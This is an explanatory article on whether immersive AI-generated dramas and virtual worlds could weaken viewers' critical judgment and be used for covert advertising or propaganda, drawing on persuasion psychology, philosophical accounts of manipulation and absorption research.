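# Absorption and suggestibility in immersive AI-generated media as a manipulation risk

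## The claim that immersive generated media weaken judgment

Immersive AI-generated media are videos and virtual environments produced by an AI model, sometimes for one person and sometimes while that person is watching. Psychologists have studied for decades how people become engrossed in stories, films and virtual places, and whether engrossed people are easier to sway. There is now a new reason to ask, because a company or political campaign could tailor a film to each viewer. The worry is that people engrossed in such media stop checking what they are told, and that somebody will exploit this.

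A man might put on a headset and ask for a drama set in a fishing town, which a model generates as he watches. Over half an hour he grows fond of the harbourmaster. She mentions that she has slept better since she moved her savings into an annuity, and she names the firm that sold it to her. He mutters that annuities are a rip-off. Two scenes later her brother makes the same complaint, and she kindly talks him round by answering that objection. The firm paid for both conversations. The man takes off the headset thinking that he has seen a good drama, and with a slightly better opinion of annuities. The same method could promote a candidate for mayor with few changes.

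No company sells this whole experience in December 2026. Most of its parts exist separately, some as products and some only as demonstrations.

### What the technology can do in late 2026

Generated video (video made by an AI model instead of a camera or a human animator) still comes mostly in short clips. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced Google's newest video model on November 5, with clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30% price cut. The previous version stopped at 10 seconds, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). Users can extend a clip into a longer sequence with the same characters and props, and revise it with a series of typed requests. Google presents this as an easy way to make variants of a video for different audiences. Subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top consumer plan, get the model in the Gemini app, and nonpaying users can make 15-second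 clips in Google Vids. The video company Higgsfield may now allow videos of more than ten minutes, according to *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (gen-ai.news, 2026), though the source is a news-summary site, so the figure deserves some caution.

Public interest in generated video has been uneven. Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app peaked at more than three million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to AppFigures data in IBTimes UK. In March, OpenAI said it would close the app, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

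Commercial products can also put real people in generated videos. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* explains how an adult can record their face and voice and then appear in generated videos. They can also share the avatar with friends to use in their own videos. If the owner later withdraws permission, friends can't make new videos with the avatar, but their existing ones remain. Google does not offer avatars in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and making videos with one requires a paid plan. A drama in which a viewer's sister plays the harbourmaster is therefore technically possible, at least in 15-second pieces and with the sister's consent.

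A generated world is a virtual environment that an AI model produces and may alter while the user is in it. Google's Genie 4 is the main product of this kind that consumers can buy. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) described it in October, when only selected testers had access. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to AI Ultra subscribers on November 18. Users type a description of a scene, move through it, and type changes as they go, such as new weather, a new character or an event. Characters can talk to the user, and their dialogue adapts as the scene changes. A second model, Gemini, monitors the scene, breaks the user's request into steps and revises those steps when the user interferes.

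Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, while Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction. Objects and visual details drift more as a session runs on, and Google DeepMind lists exchanges between users and several independent characters as an unsolved research problem. With these limits, a character like the harbourmaster would probably not last until her third scene.

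Runway, a company that makes video models, has shown a system without a fixed time limit, though only as a research preview. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes worlds that run live with sound, at a modest resolution (720p) and 24 frames a second. Runway splits a world into a lasting part (the setting, the characters, the physical rules) and a stream of timed events. Each event is a piece of text addressed to a character or to the scene. Speech is one kind of event, so whoever writes to the stream can make a character say a given sentence halfway through a scene. In one demonstration, a player crosses a desert while a second person, the "director", turns sunset to night around them. An advertiser could take the director's role. But the user or director steers with text and camera movement, and neither Runway nor Google describes using a viewer's facial expressions or pulse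 as input.

Headsets can already play a generated clip on a virtual screen. Stepping into a generated world is harder, because headsets draw a separate image for each eye and usually refresh it at least 72 times a second. The audience is also shrinking. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) put shipments of virtual reality headsets in the second quarter of 2026 at 18% below the year before. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* cites the research firm Omdia's worldwide total of 1.9 million headsets and glasses for the first half of the year. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) uses a different count and shows the second-quarter total up 5.1%, but the growth came from glasses, and virtual reality headsets fell by 38%. Most display glasses show a screen in front of the eyes and leave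 the room visible around it, so they would suit the fishing town poorly. Meta, the largest maker, plans to release new virtual reality glasses in spring 2027 at $1,299.99, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

For now, most people probably encounter generated media on a phone or laptop. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, expects this to change and thinks that AI-powered eyewear could replace the phone as the main way into digital life within five years. Headset sales in 2026 do not support this prediction, but sales of smart glasses might.

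### Immersion and presence

People use "immersive" to describe both a technology and the feeling it produces. Immersion is how fully the technology surrounds the senses and responds to movement. Engineers can measure it without asking the user, for example from the width of the picture or the delay between a turn of the head and the new image. Presence is the user's feeling of being in the place that the display shows. Researchers mostly measure it by asking users, though they also watch for behaviour such as stepping back from a virtual ledge. Two people can wear the same headset and feel different levels of presence, for example if one of them keeps noticing the strap.

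Some gains in immersion add more presence than others. Rosenberg, who built an early augmented reality system at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the 1990s, argues that the brain needs consistent sensations more than detailed ones. A dark room feels perfectly real even when a person can barely see the furniture, but it would stop feeling real if their leg passed through the table. In that early work, a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could stop people from accepting a virtual object as part of the room. Rosenberg is writing about virtual objects in real rooms, which differs slightly from feeling present in a virtual place. If his point also applies to generated worlds, sharper pictures will add little presence, and the drifting objects in Genie 4 will reduce it a lot.

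The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. A researcher who gives half the participants a headset and the other half a flat screen has varied immersion. If the headset group is more persuaded by a message, the cause may be presence, the novelty of the headset, or the fact that people wearing one can't glance at a phone.

### The worry in five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five claims.

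1. Generated media can produce absorption, narrative transportation and presence.
2. These states weaken critical evaluation.
3. Personalisation and live adaptation enlarge the effect.
4. Parties with an interest in doing so will use it in ways that amount to manipulation.
5. Existing safeguards do not prevent this.

Absorption, in the first premise, means giving an experience one's full attention, and narrative transportation means involvement in a story through attention, imagery and feeling. Novels and films produce both, so generated media probably can too, though they might do it badly. Fifteen seconds gives a viewer little time to become absorbed, faces that change between shots disrupt involvement in a story, and some viewers may be reluctant to engage with a drama that they know no person wrote.

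The second premise is a claim about psychology, not about AI as such. Critical evaluation means judging a message by the quality of its reasons, evidence and source. Engrossed viewers may change their minds because they heard a good reason, so a change of mind does not by itself show that their critical evaluation has weakened. Absorption could even improve it, if people who attend closely to a story also notice when a character's figures do not add up.

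Personalisation fits content to what is known about a person before they see it. In the scene, that could mean casting a widow because the viewer lost his wife. Live adaptation changes content during the encounter in response to what the person says, does or shows physically, as when the brother repeats the muttered objection. Rosenberg argues for the third premise by analogy with selling. A good salesperson talks with the customer, finds out their reservations and works on those instead of handing over a brochure. Experiments on adaptive chatbots test a version of this in text. The premise would fail if one well-made message for everybody worked about as well, or if viewers noticed the tailoring and resented it.

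The fourth premise concerns manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgment, often covertly. Much advertising does not fit this definition, but Rosenberg describes two forms that might. A virtual product placement is a paid-for object or event that blends into what the user sees. For example, a user might see a passer-by in their favourite team's jersey advertising a sports bar up the street, while other people nearby might not see the passer-by at all. A virtual spokesperson is a simulated character that promotes something through conversation. Rosenberg does not regard upselling by such characters as a threat to society, and worries more about the same methods being used for propaganda. Rosenberg's account is a forecast, argued from incentives and illustrated with short films.

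Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* records a November 2026 feature that publishes generated adverts straight to Google's advertising campaigns and tracks their performance daily. Ordinary advertisers want such a feature, and it is not evidence of manipulation, but it does let them find out quickly which version of an advert works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can match what humans write in experiments on influence, which is evidence about capability but not about intent.

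The last premise concerns existing safeguards. Google DeepMind puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into everything that Genie 4 generates. Software can detect it, but the man in the headset cannot see it, and it would not identify who paid for the harbourmaster's lines. Rosenberg also wants virtual products to glow or shimmer, and spokespersons to look different from real people and announce their sponsor. Studies would have to test whether these measures help a viewer who is already engrossed. Existing advertising law may cover the annuity scene well enough but not be enforced.

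The full argument needs all five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). This estimate is crude, since the premises can be partly true and are surely related, but it is a useful check on an argument whose steps each sound plausible.

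The problem can remain even if one of the premises is false. If the second is false, and engrossed viewers judge messages as well as anyone, a persuader who knows a great deal about them and answers every doubt immediately could still mislead them. The remedy would then have little to do with headsets. If only the third is false, generated drama poses much the same problem as film and television but costs less to make.

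### Two statistics

Most of the evidence on the first three premises comes in one of two forms. The first, the standardised mean difference, compares two groups. The researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals are spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

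For example, men in many countries are on average about 13 centimetres taller than women, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 7 centimetres, so the difference is roughly 1.9 standard deviations (d = 1.9). A difference this large means that a randomly chosen man will be taller than a randomly chosen woman about nine times in ten. Effects in persuasion research are usually far smaller. With a d of 0.2, a random person who saw the message scores higher than a random person who did not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A small effect can still matter, because if half of an audience already leans towards a candidate, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would bring that to about 58%.

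The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two measurements are related across people. It runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. The heights of fathers and their adult sons correlate at about 0.5. A father who is 10 centimetres taller than average tends to have sons about 5 centimetres taller than average, though there are many exceptions. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, here a quarter.

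A correlation doesn't show the direction of cause. If viewers who report more absorption also agree more with a film's message, absorption may have made them more receptive, or people who already agreed may have enjoyed the film more. Random assignment to groups addresses this problem, so a modest standardised mean difference (d) from a good experiment can be stronger evidence of an effect than a large correlation (r) from a survey. The two measures also use different scales. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so an r of 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 0.63.

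## Critical evaluation and manipulation: definitions and tests

To test whether engrossed people evaluate messages badly, researchers must first define what evaluating them well involves. For the man in the fishing-town drama, it would take four abilities. He would weigh the harbourmaster's argument and notice that one woman's good sleep is poor evidence about an annuity's fees. He would raise his own objections, as he began to do when he muttered that annuities are a rip-off. A month later, he would remember that he had heard about the firm from a character in a drama, not from his sister. Finally, he would recognise that somebody was trying to sell him something.

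These abilities can fail separately. A viewer may recognise that a drama is an advert but be unable to say what is wrong with its argument, or may find the flaw without considering who paid for the drama. Evidence that headset users forget sources more often would therefore not show that they evaluate arguments badly.

### Careful thought and shortcuts

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) noted that two theories from the 1980s inspired most later research on persuasion. One was the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built around how much a person thinks about a message. Elaboration is their term for scrutinising the arguments that bear on the issue. According to TheorizeIt, a reference site on theories, people who elaborate a lot take the central route, and what they think afterwards depends largely on the quality of the arguments. People who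 elaborate little take the peripheral route and rely on simple rules and cues, such as whether they like the speaker. Which route they take depends on their motivation and their ability to think. For example, a man about to retire has more motivation than a student to think about annuities, but a ringing fire alarm would make it hard for either of them to do so.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested this by showing students a magazine advert for a disposable razor. The advert made either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports stars or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The researchers also gave some students a reason to care about the product. Argument quality affected those students more, while the endorser affected the others more.

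Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model draws a similar line between systematic thought and heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right", but it puts more emphasis on people using both at once. Someone who trusts an expert may read her vague claim generously, so the heuristic affects the careful thought. People also stop thinking once they feel confident enough for the decision at hand, and reaching that point takes less thought when choosing a soup than when choosing a pension.

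Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division and argue for a single route. In their view, an expert's endorsement is evidence just as a statistic is, and people reason from both in the same way. Endorsements and arguments may seem to work differently in experiments only because researchers tend to describe the endorser in one line and the arguments in several paragraphs. This dispute is unresolved, but it matters little here because, on any of the three theories, people who cannot or will not think about a message should be worse at telling a good detailed argument from a poor one.

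### What distraction does to objections

Counterarguing means producing objections to a message while receiving it or soon after. Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby published the classic experiment on it in 1964. Students heard a speech attacking college fraternities while watching either the speaker or a funny silent film about a painter. Fraternity members who watched the film moved further towards the speaker's view than members who watched the speaker. Students outside the fraternities, who had less reason to object, showed no such difference. Festinger and Maccoby concluded that the film had kept the members from silently arguing back. But the film might also have put them in a good mood, and the researchers had not counted their objections.

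Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested these explanations against each other in 1976. Students heard either strong or weak arguments about tuition fees while recording where on a screen an X flashed, and the researchers increased the distraction by flashing the X more often. If distraction simply makes people agreeable, it should make both strong and weak arguments more persuasive. If it interrupts thinking, it should make weak arguments more persuasive, because listeners lose their objections, and strong arguments less persuasive, because they lose their favourable thoughts. The results fitted the second prediction. Macmillan's textbook figure *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* shows the pattern for a message proposing a tuition cut. Mildly distracted students agreed with the cut when the arguments were strong and disagreed when they were weak, while the strength of the arguments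 made no difference to highly distracted students.

Distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. Distracted people also rely more on the mood the message has put them in. Extra time to think can reverse both effects, but viewers don't get that time when a drama moves straight on to the next scene.

These results are not evidence about absorption, because a student counting flashes is attending to something other than the message, whereas the man in the headset is attending closely to the drama that contains it. The drama may have much the same effect as the silent comedy if he is watching a storm come into the harbour while the harbourmaster talks, but not if he is listening to her. Researchers therefore need to know where the viewer's attention goes before they can use the theories to predict the effect of absorption.

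### Remembering the source and spotting the seller

To keep discounting a claim because of who made it, a person has to remember who made it. Psych Web's *Persuasion and Attitude Change* describes the sleeper effect, in which a message from a disreputable source gains influence over time because people remember the message and forget the source. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported it in 1949 after studying a propaganda film that the US Army showed to soldiers. The man might dismiss the harbourmaster's remark on the evening he hears it, and in the spring recall only that annuities help people sleep. An experiment that ends when the headset comes off would miss this, so researchers would have to ask participants where they learned each claim, and ask again some weeks later.

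The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994, describes how people recognise attempts to persuade them. Over a lifetime, people learn how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, and they combine this with what they know about the topic and the particular persuader. A remark's meaning changes once they see it as a tactic. For example, "That coat really suits you" is less informative from a salesperson on commission than from a friend. People can recognise a tactic without resisting it. A shopper may see through the compliment and still buy the coat because it is warm.

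People can also be too suspicious, so a fair test of whether they can detect advertising needs both sponsored and unsponsored dramas. If 70% of viewers say that a sponsored drama contained an advert, but 60% of other viewers say the same of an unsponsored one, the 70% figure overstates how well viewers detect adverts. The test should probably also allow for inexperience, because most people have seen thousands of ordinary adverts but none in which a later scene was adapted to answer an objection they had voiced.

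### Why greater persuasion does not prove weaker judgment

In a hypothetical experiment, a character in a generated drama argues that her town should build a flood barrier. In the strong version, she cites the cost of the last three floods and an engineer's estimate for the barrier. In the weak version, she says the barrier would look impressive and that the next town has one. Participants watch one version, on a flat screen or in a headset, and rate their support for the barrier from 1 to 7. The table gives invented results for the flat screen and two possible results for the headset.

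| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat screen | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| Headset, if judgment weakens | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.15 | 0.5 |
| Headset, if judgment is unchanged | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.85 | 1.5 |

Discrimination is the difference between people's response to strong arguments and their response to weak ones. The headset makes people more favourable to the barrier in both the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, discrimination also falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the strength of the character's argument matters much less. In the bottom row, both scores rise by 0.6. Viewers like the barrier more, perhaps because they enjoyed the drama, but they distinguish strong arguments from weak ones as well as before.

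A researcher who tested only the strong arguments would be badly misled, because the less worrying case would produce the larger effect. The headset would add 0.4 points if judgment had weakened and 0.6 if it had not. The table leaves out another possibility. If the headset raised the score for strong arguments to 5.8 and left the score for weak arguments at 3.5, persuasion would increase because judgment had improved.

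The study therefore has to vary two things at once, the medium and the strength of the arguments, and assign people at random to the four combinations. Its main result is the change in discrimination:

change = (strong − weak, headset) − (strong − weak, flat screen) = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0

Priska Breves varied argument strength this way in an experiment on presence. Researchers can use the same design to study absorption by comparing a more and a less absorbing version of a drama. The speeches must be the same in both versions, and a separate group should rate the arguments beforehand to confirm that people who think about them find one set stronger.

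This design needs many participants because it compares two differences, each of them uncertain. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.0 in discrimination. To detect a fall of 0.3, they need about 3,100, four times as many as they would need to detect a difference of 0.3 in average persuasion. A study of 200 people that finds "no significant change" in discrimination is therefore weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same.

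Even a clear fall in discrimination needs careful interpretation. If strong arguments already score 6.5 on a seven-point scale on the flat screen, their ratings can't rise much further, and discrimination may shrink for that reason alone. Headset users may also have missed half the speech because they were looking at the boats, so researchers should check what they heard. Missing the speech would still be a failure to evaluate the message, but repeating a sentence might fix it. Asking participants to list their thoughts can show whether they produced fewer objections. "Strong" means only that people find an argument convincing when they think about it, so a strong argument can still be wrong, for example if the engineer's estimate is false.

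In the example, a persuader with a weak case would also gain more from weaker judgment than one with a strong case. In the middle row, the headset adds 1.4 points for the weak case and 0.4 for the strong one. A dishonest charity would therefore have much more reason to buy headsets than an honest one, though both would have some.

### Three accounts of manipulation

A fall in discrimination would not be enough to show manipulation, because the viewer might be tired or the drama exciting, without anyone taking advantage of the fall. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires, and legal definitions add conditions such as harm.

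Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) examines the old idea that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case, although such adverts are almost certainly far less effective than their reputation suggests. Taken literally, this account leaves out guilt trips and nagging, since the victim of a guilt trip thinks about it a great deal. But if the account covers every influence other than rational argument, it counts dressing well for a first date and graphic warnings about smoking as manipulation.

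Noggle himself thinks that manipulators induce mistakes. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little. Iago induces several of these in Othello. Noggle also counts giving in to pressure against one's better judgment as a mistake, so nagging is manipulation too.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats secrecy as central to manipulation. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition covers much of what worries people about personalised media. For example, a system may detect that a viewer is lonely and make a character especially kind to him for that reason, without the viewer knowing why.

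Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulators sometimes act openly. He borrows an example in which a recovering alcoholic and a colleague are competing for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, openly hoping that she will relapse. This looks manipulative even though she knows what he is doing. Defenders of the covert account can reply that he is tempting her, and that she can weigh a temptation she knows about like any other consideration. That reply seems weak here, because her difficulty is that she cannot weigh the temptation to drink in that way.

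Klenk's other objection is that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, whether a salesman manipulated a customer depends on whether the customer noticed. This definition could also encourage governments to train audiences to be more vigilant instead of restraining advertisers. A defender could reply that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide the influence. Klenk accepts that this would solve the problem, but points out that Susser and colleagues reject it.

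Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get somebody to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. A car salesman who appeals to a customer's vanity only because that sells cars is manipulating the customer, even if he sincerely thinks the car is a good fit. On this account parents manipulate small children fairly often, but Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that this kind is usually permissible. In *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025), he makes a similar point about systems that promote healthier behaviour, which can use manipulative means for a good end.

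The careless-influence account has an advantage for generated media because it may be hard to find anyone who intended the result. A company could tell a model to try a thousand versions of the harbourmaster and keep the one that sells the most annuities. That version might exploit grief even though no employee thought of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses, including that manipulation needs no intention and that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. Another is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. Blaming designers seems the most useful response in practice because it gives them a reason to check the version the model selects.

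### Four cases

The accounts disagree about some quite ordinary examples, and about one that is less ordinary.

| Case | Does it bypass reason? | Does it covertly exploit a weakness? | Is it careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis for pain, with the patient's consent | Partly | No | Arguably |
| A charity film in a headset | Only on a loose reading | No, if its purpose is clear | Depends on the makers |
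| A novel that changes a reader's politics | Only on a loose reading | Usually not | Usually not |
| A virtual passer-by who is secretly an advert | Not on a literal reading | Yes | Probably |

In the hypnosis case, a patient with a burned hand agrees to hypnosis before a nurse changes the dressing. The clinician suggests that the hand is becoming cool and numb. The suggestion bypasses her reason and gives her no grounds for feeling numb. But she chose the treatment for good reasons after the clinician had explained it, so calling this manipulation would be odd unless one ignores what happened before the session. Her consent has limits, however. If the clinician slipped in a suggestion that she recommend the clinic to her friends, it would probably count as manipulation on all three accounts.

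A charity film might put the viewer in a flooded village beside a girl who has lost her home. The charity gives its name at the start and asks for money at the end. Nothing important is hidden, and most of the influence is emotional. On Klenk's account, whether the film is manipulative depends largely on why the makers chose the girl. They may have picked her because her situation is typical and shows what the money is for. Or they may have tested twenty children and kept the one who raised the most, without caring what viewers learned. The two films could be identical, so viewers could not tell them apart, and a regulator would need to see the makers' records to do so.

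Suppose a novel about a miners' strike makes a reader more favourable to trade unions. She has days to think about the book and could easily say it influenced her. The novelist presumably believes strikes are roughly as the book portrays them and wants readers to see that. A hidden sponsor would complicate the case. In 1958, the CIA secretly had *Doctor Zhivago* printed in Russian and passed copies to Soviet visitors at the Brussels World's Fair. The readers did not know who had paid for the printing, which might have mattered to them, but Boris Pasternak had written the book for his own reasons.

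Rosenberg's virtual passer-by, a fan who advertises a sports bar, is a problem for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The user sees a fan, infers that fans like the bar and decides to try it. He has reasoned sensibly from a false belief, so his reason has not, on a literal reading, been bypassed. Noggle's induced mistakes and the covert account both handle this case better. But if a friend then tells the user that she can't see any passer-by, he may work out that it was an advertisement. If he does, Susser and colleagues would have to call this a failed attempt at manipulation, even though the advertiser's conduct is the same.

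The careless-influence account does not fully cover this case either. An advertiser might show the passer-by only to people who would enjoy the bar, and choose the jersey because the bar screens that team's matches. This advertiser cares about revealing a reason but still passes off an advert as a person. A definition that covers these cases must include both bypassing judgment and exploiting its weaknesses, and treat secrecy as common but not essential.

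### Emotion and imagery as information

Vivid images and strong feelings sometimes improve judgment, though much of the suspicion of immersive media rests on the idea that they get in its way. Many drivers have read that a foot of moving water can carry away a small car, and some drive into floodwater anyway. A headset film from the driver's seat, in which the steering stops working and the car begins to drift, might convince them of the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about graphic portrayals of texting while driving, which are not obviously manipulative even when they contain no new facts. Moral arguments often need imagination too. Someone who asks "how would you feel if he did that to you?" is usually making a fair appeal to feeling. Klenk adds that people often have good reasons for emotions they have not reflected on.

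This reply is right, but it doesn't show that any particular film informs its viewers. The film about the car would be just as frightening if such accidents happened once a century. Noggle's idea that an emotion can fail to suit its situation suggests a way to check whether a film does. Fear should be greater when the danger is greater, and sympathy should lead to larger gifts when the gifts do more good.

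Researchers can test this by extending the discrimination test from arguments to feelings. They could make two versions of the charity film, in which the same donation rehouses either fifty families or one. If flat-screen viewers give more when it rehouses fifty, but headset viewers give the same amount either way, the headset has made their sympathy less responsive to the facts. If the headset widens the gap in donations between the two versions, the imagery has helped viewers understand what is at stake. People are often insensitive to numbers like these even on paper, so a headset audience that ignores them may be doing no worse than anyone else.

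## Absorption: being engrossed in an experience

Absorption is the broadest of the states in the argument about immersive media, because people can be absorbed by a sunset or a piece of music as well as by a story. The psychologists Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson introduced it as a personality trait in 1974, while studying why some people respond to hypnosis more readily than others. Terhune and Jamieson (2021), in *Hallucinations and the meaning and structure of absorption*, quote their definition of it as total attention, with "a full commitment of available perceptual, motoric, imaginative and ideational resources" to one thing. Someone absorbed in the fishing-town drama would have his eyes, imagination and thoughts on the harbour, and might lean when the boat tips.

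Taken literally, this definition almost implies that absorption weakens judgment, because a man who has committed all his attention to the harbour has none left to wonder who paid for it. But the definition describes an extreme, and the usual questionnaire can't measure how close anyone comes to it.

### The Tellegen Absorption Scale

People answer true or false to 34 statements about themselves and score one point for each they mark true. One statement is roughly that they get so involved in a film that they forget themselves and feel they are taking part. Others concern watching clouds change shape, finding that smells have colours, and sensing someone who is not physically there. *The Sensory and Perceptual Scaffolding of Absorption, Inner Speech, and Self* gives another example of drifting into thought during a routine task and finding a few minutes later that the task is finished. High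 scores are common. Murray, Fox and Pettifer (2007), in *Absorption, dissociation, locus of control and presence in virtual reality*, gave the scale to 64 people who had answered university adverts, and they averaged 21.8.

Jamieson (2005), in *The Modified Tellegen Absorption Scale*, analysed 352 people's answers to a version of the scale with graded replies. The statements fell into five related groups: imaginative involvement, enjoyment of nature, altered states of consciousness, mixing of the senses, and sensing an unseen person. Only imaginative involvement has much to do with films. Two people can therefore get the same score even if one loses herself in every drama she watches and the other mostly has unusual perceptions.

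This mixture can mislead researchers. Terhune and Jamieson discuss a study in which people with higher absorption scores more often felt that a god or spirit was near them. Two statements on the absorption scale are about sensing someone nearby, so part of the correlation came from measuring similar experiences twice.

Tellegen offered three interpretations of the trait, and according to Terhune and Jamieson, almost no research has tested which of them the scale measures. The first is total attention, and the second is a readiness to let the sense of self and its boundaries change. The third, from 1981, is a switch between an instrumental attitude, in which a person plans, decides and works towards goals, and an experiential attitude, in which they are deeply and effortlessly involved in whatever is in front of them. The third interpretation gives the clearest reason to expect weaker judgment,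 because comparing an annuity's fees with its rivals' is an instrumental activity. Total attention alone gives no such reason, since a person can give total attention to a table of fees.

### Trait and state

The scale measures absorption as a trait, or lasting tendency. State absorption is how engrossed someone is at a particular time, and it can be higher or lower than their score would suggest. For example, a man who scores 8 can be so engrossed in a football match on his phone that he misses his stop.

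One measure of absorption is the cognitive absorption scale, which Ritu Agarwal and Elena Karahanna developed for people using software. *Testing Design Bioethics Methods*, which compared a digital game with a survey, lists the scale's five parts: losing track of time, focus, enjoyment, feeling in control and curiosity. Three of these could rise simply because people liked the game, so a high score may partly reflect how much they liked it.

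Researchers can change the state of absorption, for example by editing a drama so that it drags, but they can't assign anyone the trait. People with high trait scores differ from others in many ways. *Prediction of Psilocybin Response in Healthy Volunteers* mentions a strong link with proneness to fantasy and modest links with openness to experience and hypnotic susceptibility. A correlation between the trait and persuasion could come from any of these differences.

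People also differ in what absorbs them. Researchers have linked high trait absorption scores to religion, dancing, reading and art, and *Musical and non musical involvement in daily life* argues that no activity is inherently more absorbing than another. This seems too strong, because reading a thriller surely absorbs more people than filling in a tax form, but it is still a useful warning against assuming that a headset or a generated world will absorb everyone.

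### Flow, concentration, dissociation and compulsive use

Flow, which the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described in 1975, is full involvement in an activity whose difficulty matches the person's skill, with clear goals and a feeling of control. A chess player in a close game may well be in flow, and she is also absorbed, if absorption only means total attention. But she is planning constantly and judging every move harshly, so she has not given up the instrumental attitude. Her case shows that people can be engrossed and still think critically, at least about what engrosses them, though they may not notice other things, such as the logo on the chess clock.

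Weibel and Wissmath (2011), in *Immersion in Computer Games*, asked players of three games about flow and presence. In each game, the answers formed two separate groups, one about involvement in playing and the other about being in the game's world. Weibel and Wissmath conclude that flow and presence share hardly any variance, which slightly overstates the separation, because the two scores correlated at 0.42 in the role-playing game. Their flow questionnaire partly measures state absorption, because it includes a statement about being totally absorbed.

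Ordinary concentration can be as intense as absorption. A proofreader checking a novel gives the page her full attention, but she looks at the spelling and hardly follows the plot. If she becomes engrossed in the story, she is still concentrating on the page, but her purpose has changed from checking the text to following the story, and she will probably start to miss errors.

Dissociation is a disruption of the normal connections between consciousness, memory, identity and perception. The standard questionnaire, the Dissociative Experiences Scale, lists 28 experiences, many of them normal, and people report what percentage of the time they have each one. There is no sharp line between absorption and dissociation, and part of this scale measures absorption directly. Suppose a man imagines an argument with his boss while washing up, and is surprised to find the dishes clean. He would gain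 a point on the absorption scale, but dissociation questionnaires cover similar lapses. Terhune and Jamieson describe intense engagement with little awareness of one's surroundings as a form of dissociation called detachment. The man seems more absorbed than dissociated if he remembers the imaginary argument well, and more dissociated if he remembers nothing or felt unreal.

Compulsive use is a pattern, over weeks or months, of using a product despite wanting to stop or despite the harm it does. Suppose a woman watches clips on a video app for half an hour and then can't describe any of them. She may have been absorbed, although people usually remember a film that absorbed them. She may have dissociated a little, or the clips may have been forgettable. Her lost half hour is evidence of compulsive use only if it keeps happening against her wishes. Compulsive use also doesn't require absorption,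 because a man can check his phone every four minutes without becoming engrossed in anything.

### Do absorbed people feel more presence?

If easily absorbed people feel more presence, a headset might have its strongest effects on them, but the evidence for this link conflicts. Murray and colleagues found no correlation between trait absorption and presence, but a moderate one between dissociation and presence. *Presence equation* (Sas and O'Hare, 2003) found that more absorbed people felt more presence. *Correlations Between Physiological Response, Gait, Personality, and Presence in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Phillips, Interrante and colleagues) later found no significant correlation between presence and either trait.

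| | Murray and colleagues | Sas and O'Hare | Phillips and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | About 32 | 24 |
| Equipment | Headset | Desktop computer | Headset |
| Task | Search a city for a statue | Explore a building | Walk a path, later above a two-storey drop |
| Presence questionnaire | Six questions, counting only high ratings | Their own | Six similar questions, added up |
| Correlation of presence with absorption (r) | −0.037 | About 0.36 | −0.242 |
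| Correlation of presence with dissociation (r) | 0.403 | Not reported | 0.125 |

The figure of 0.36 is converted from a comparison of more and less absorbed users (t = 2.10 with 30 degrees of freedom) reported in Sas's *Individual Differences in Virtual Environments*. All three studies used Tellegen's scale, though Phillips and colleagues allowed four possible answers instead of two.

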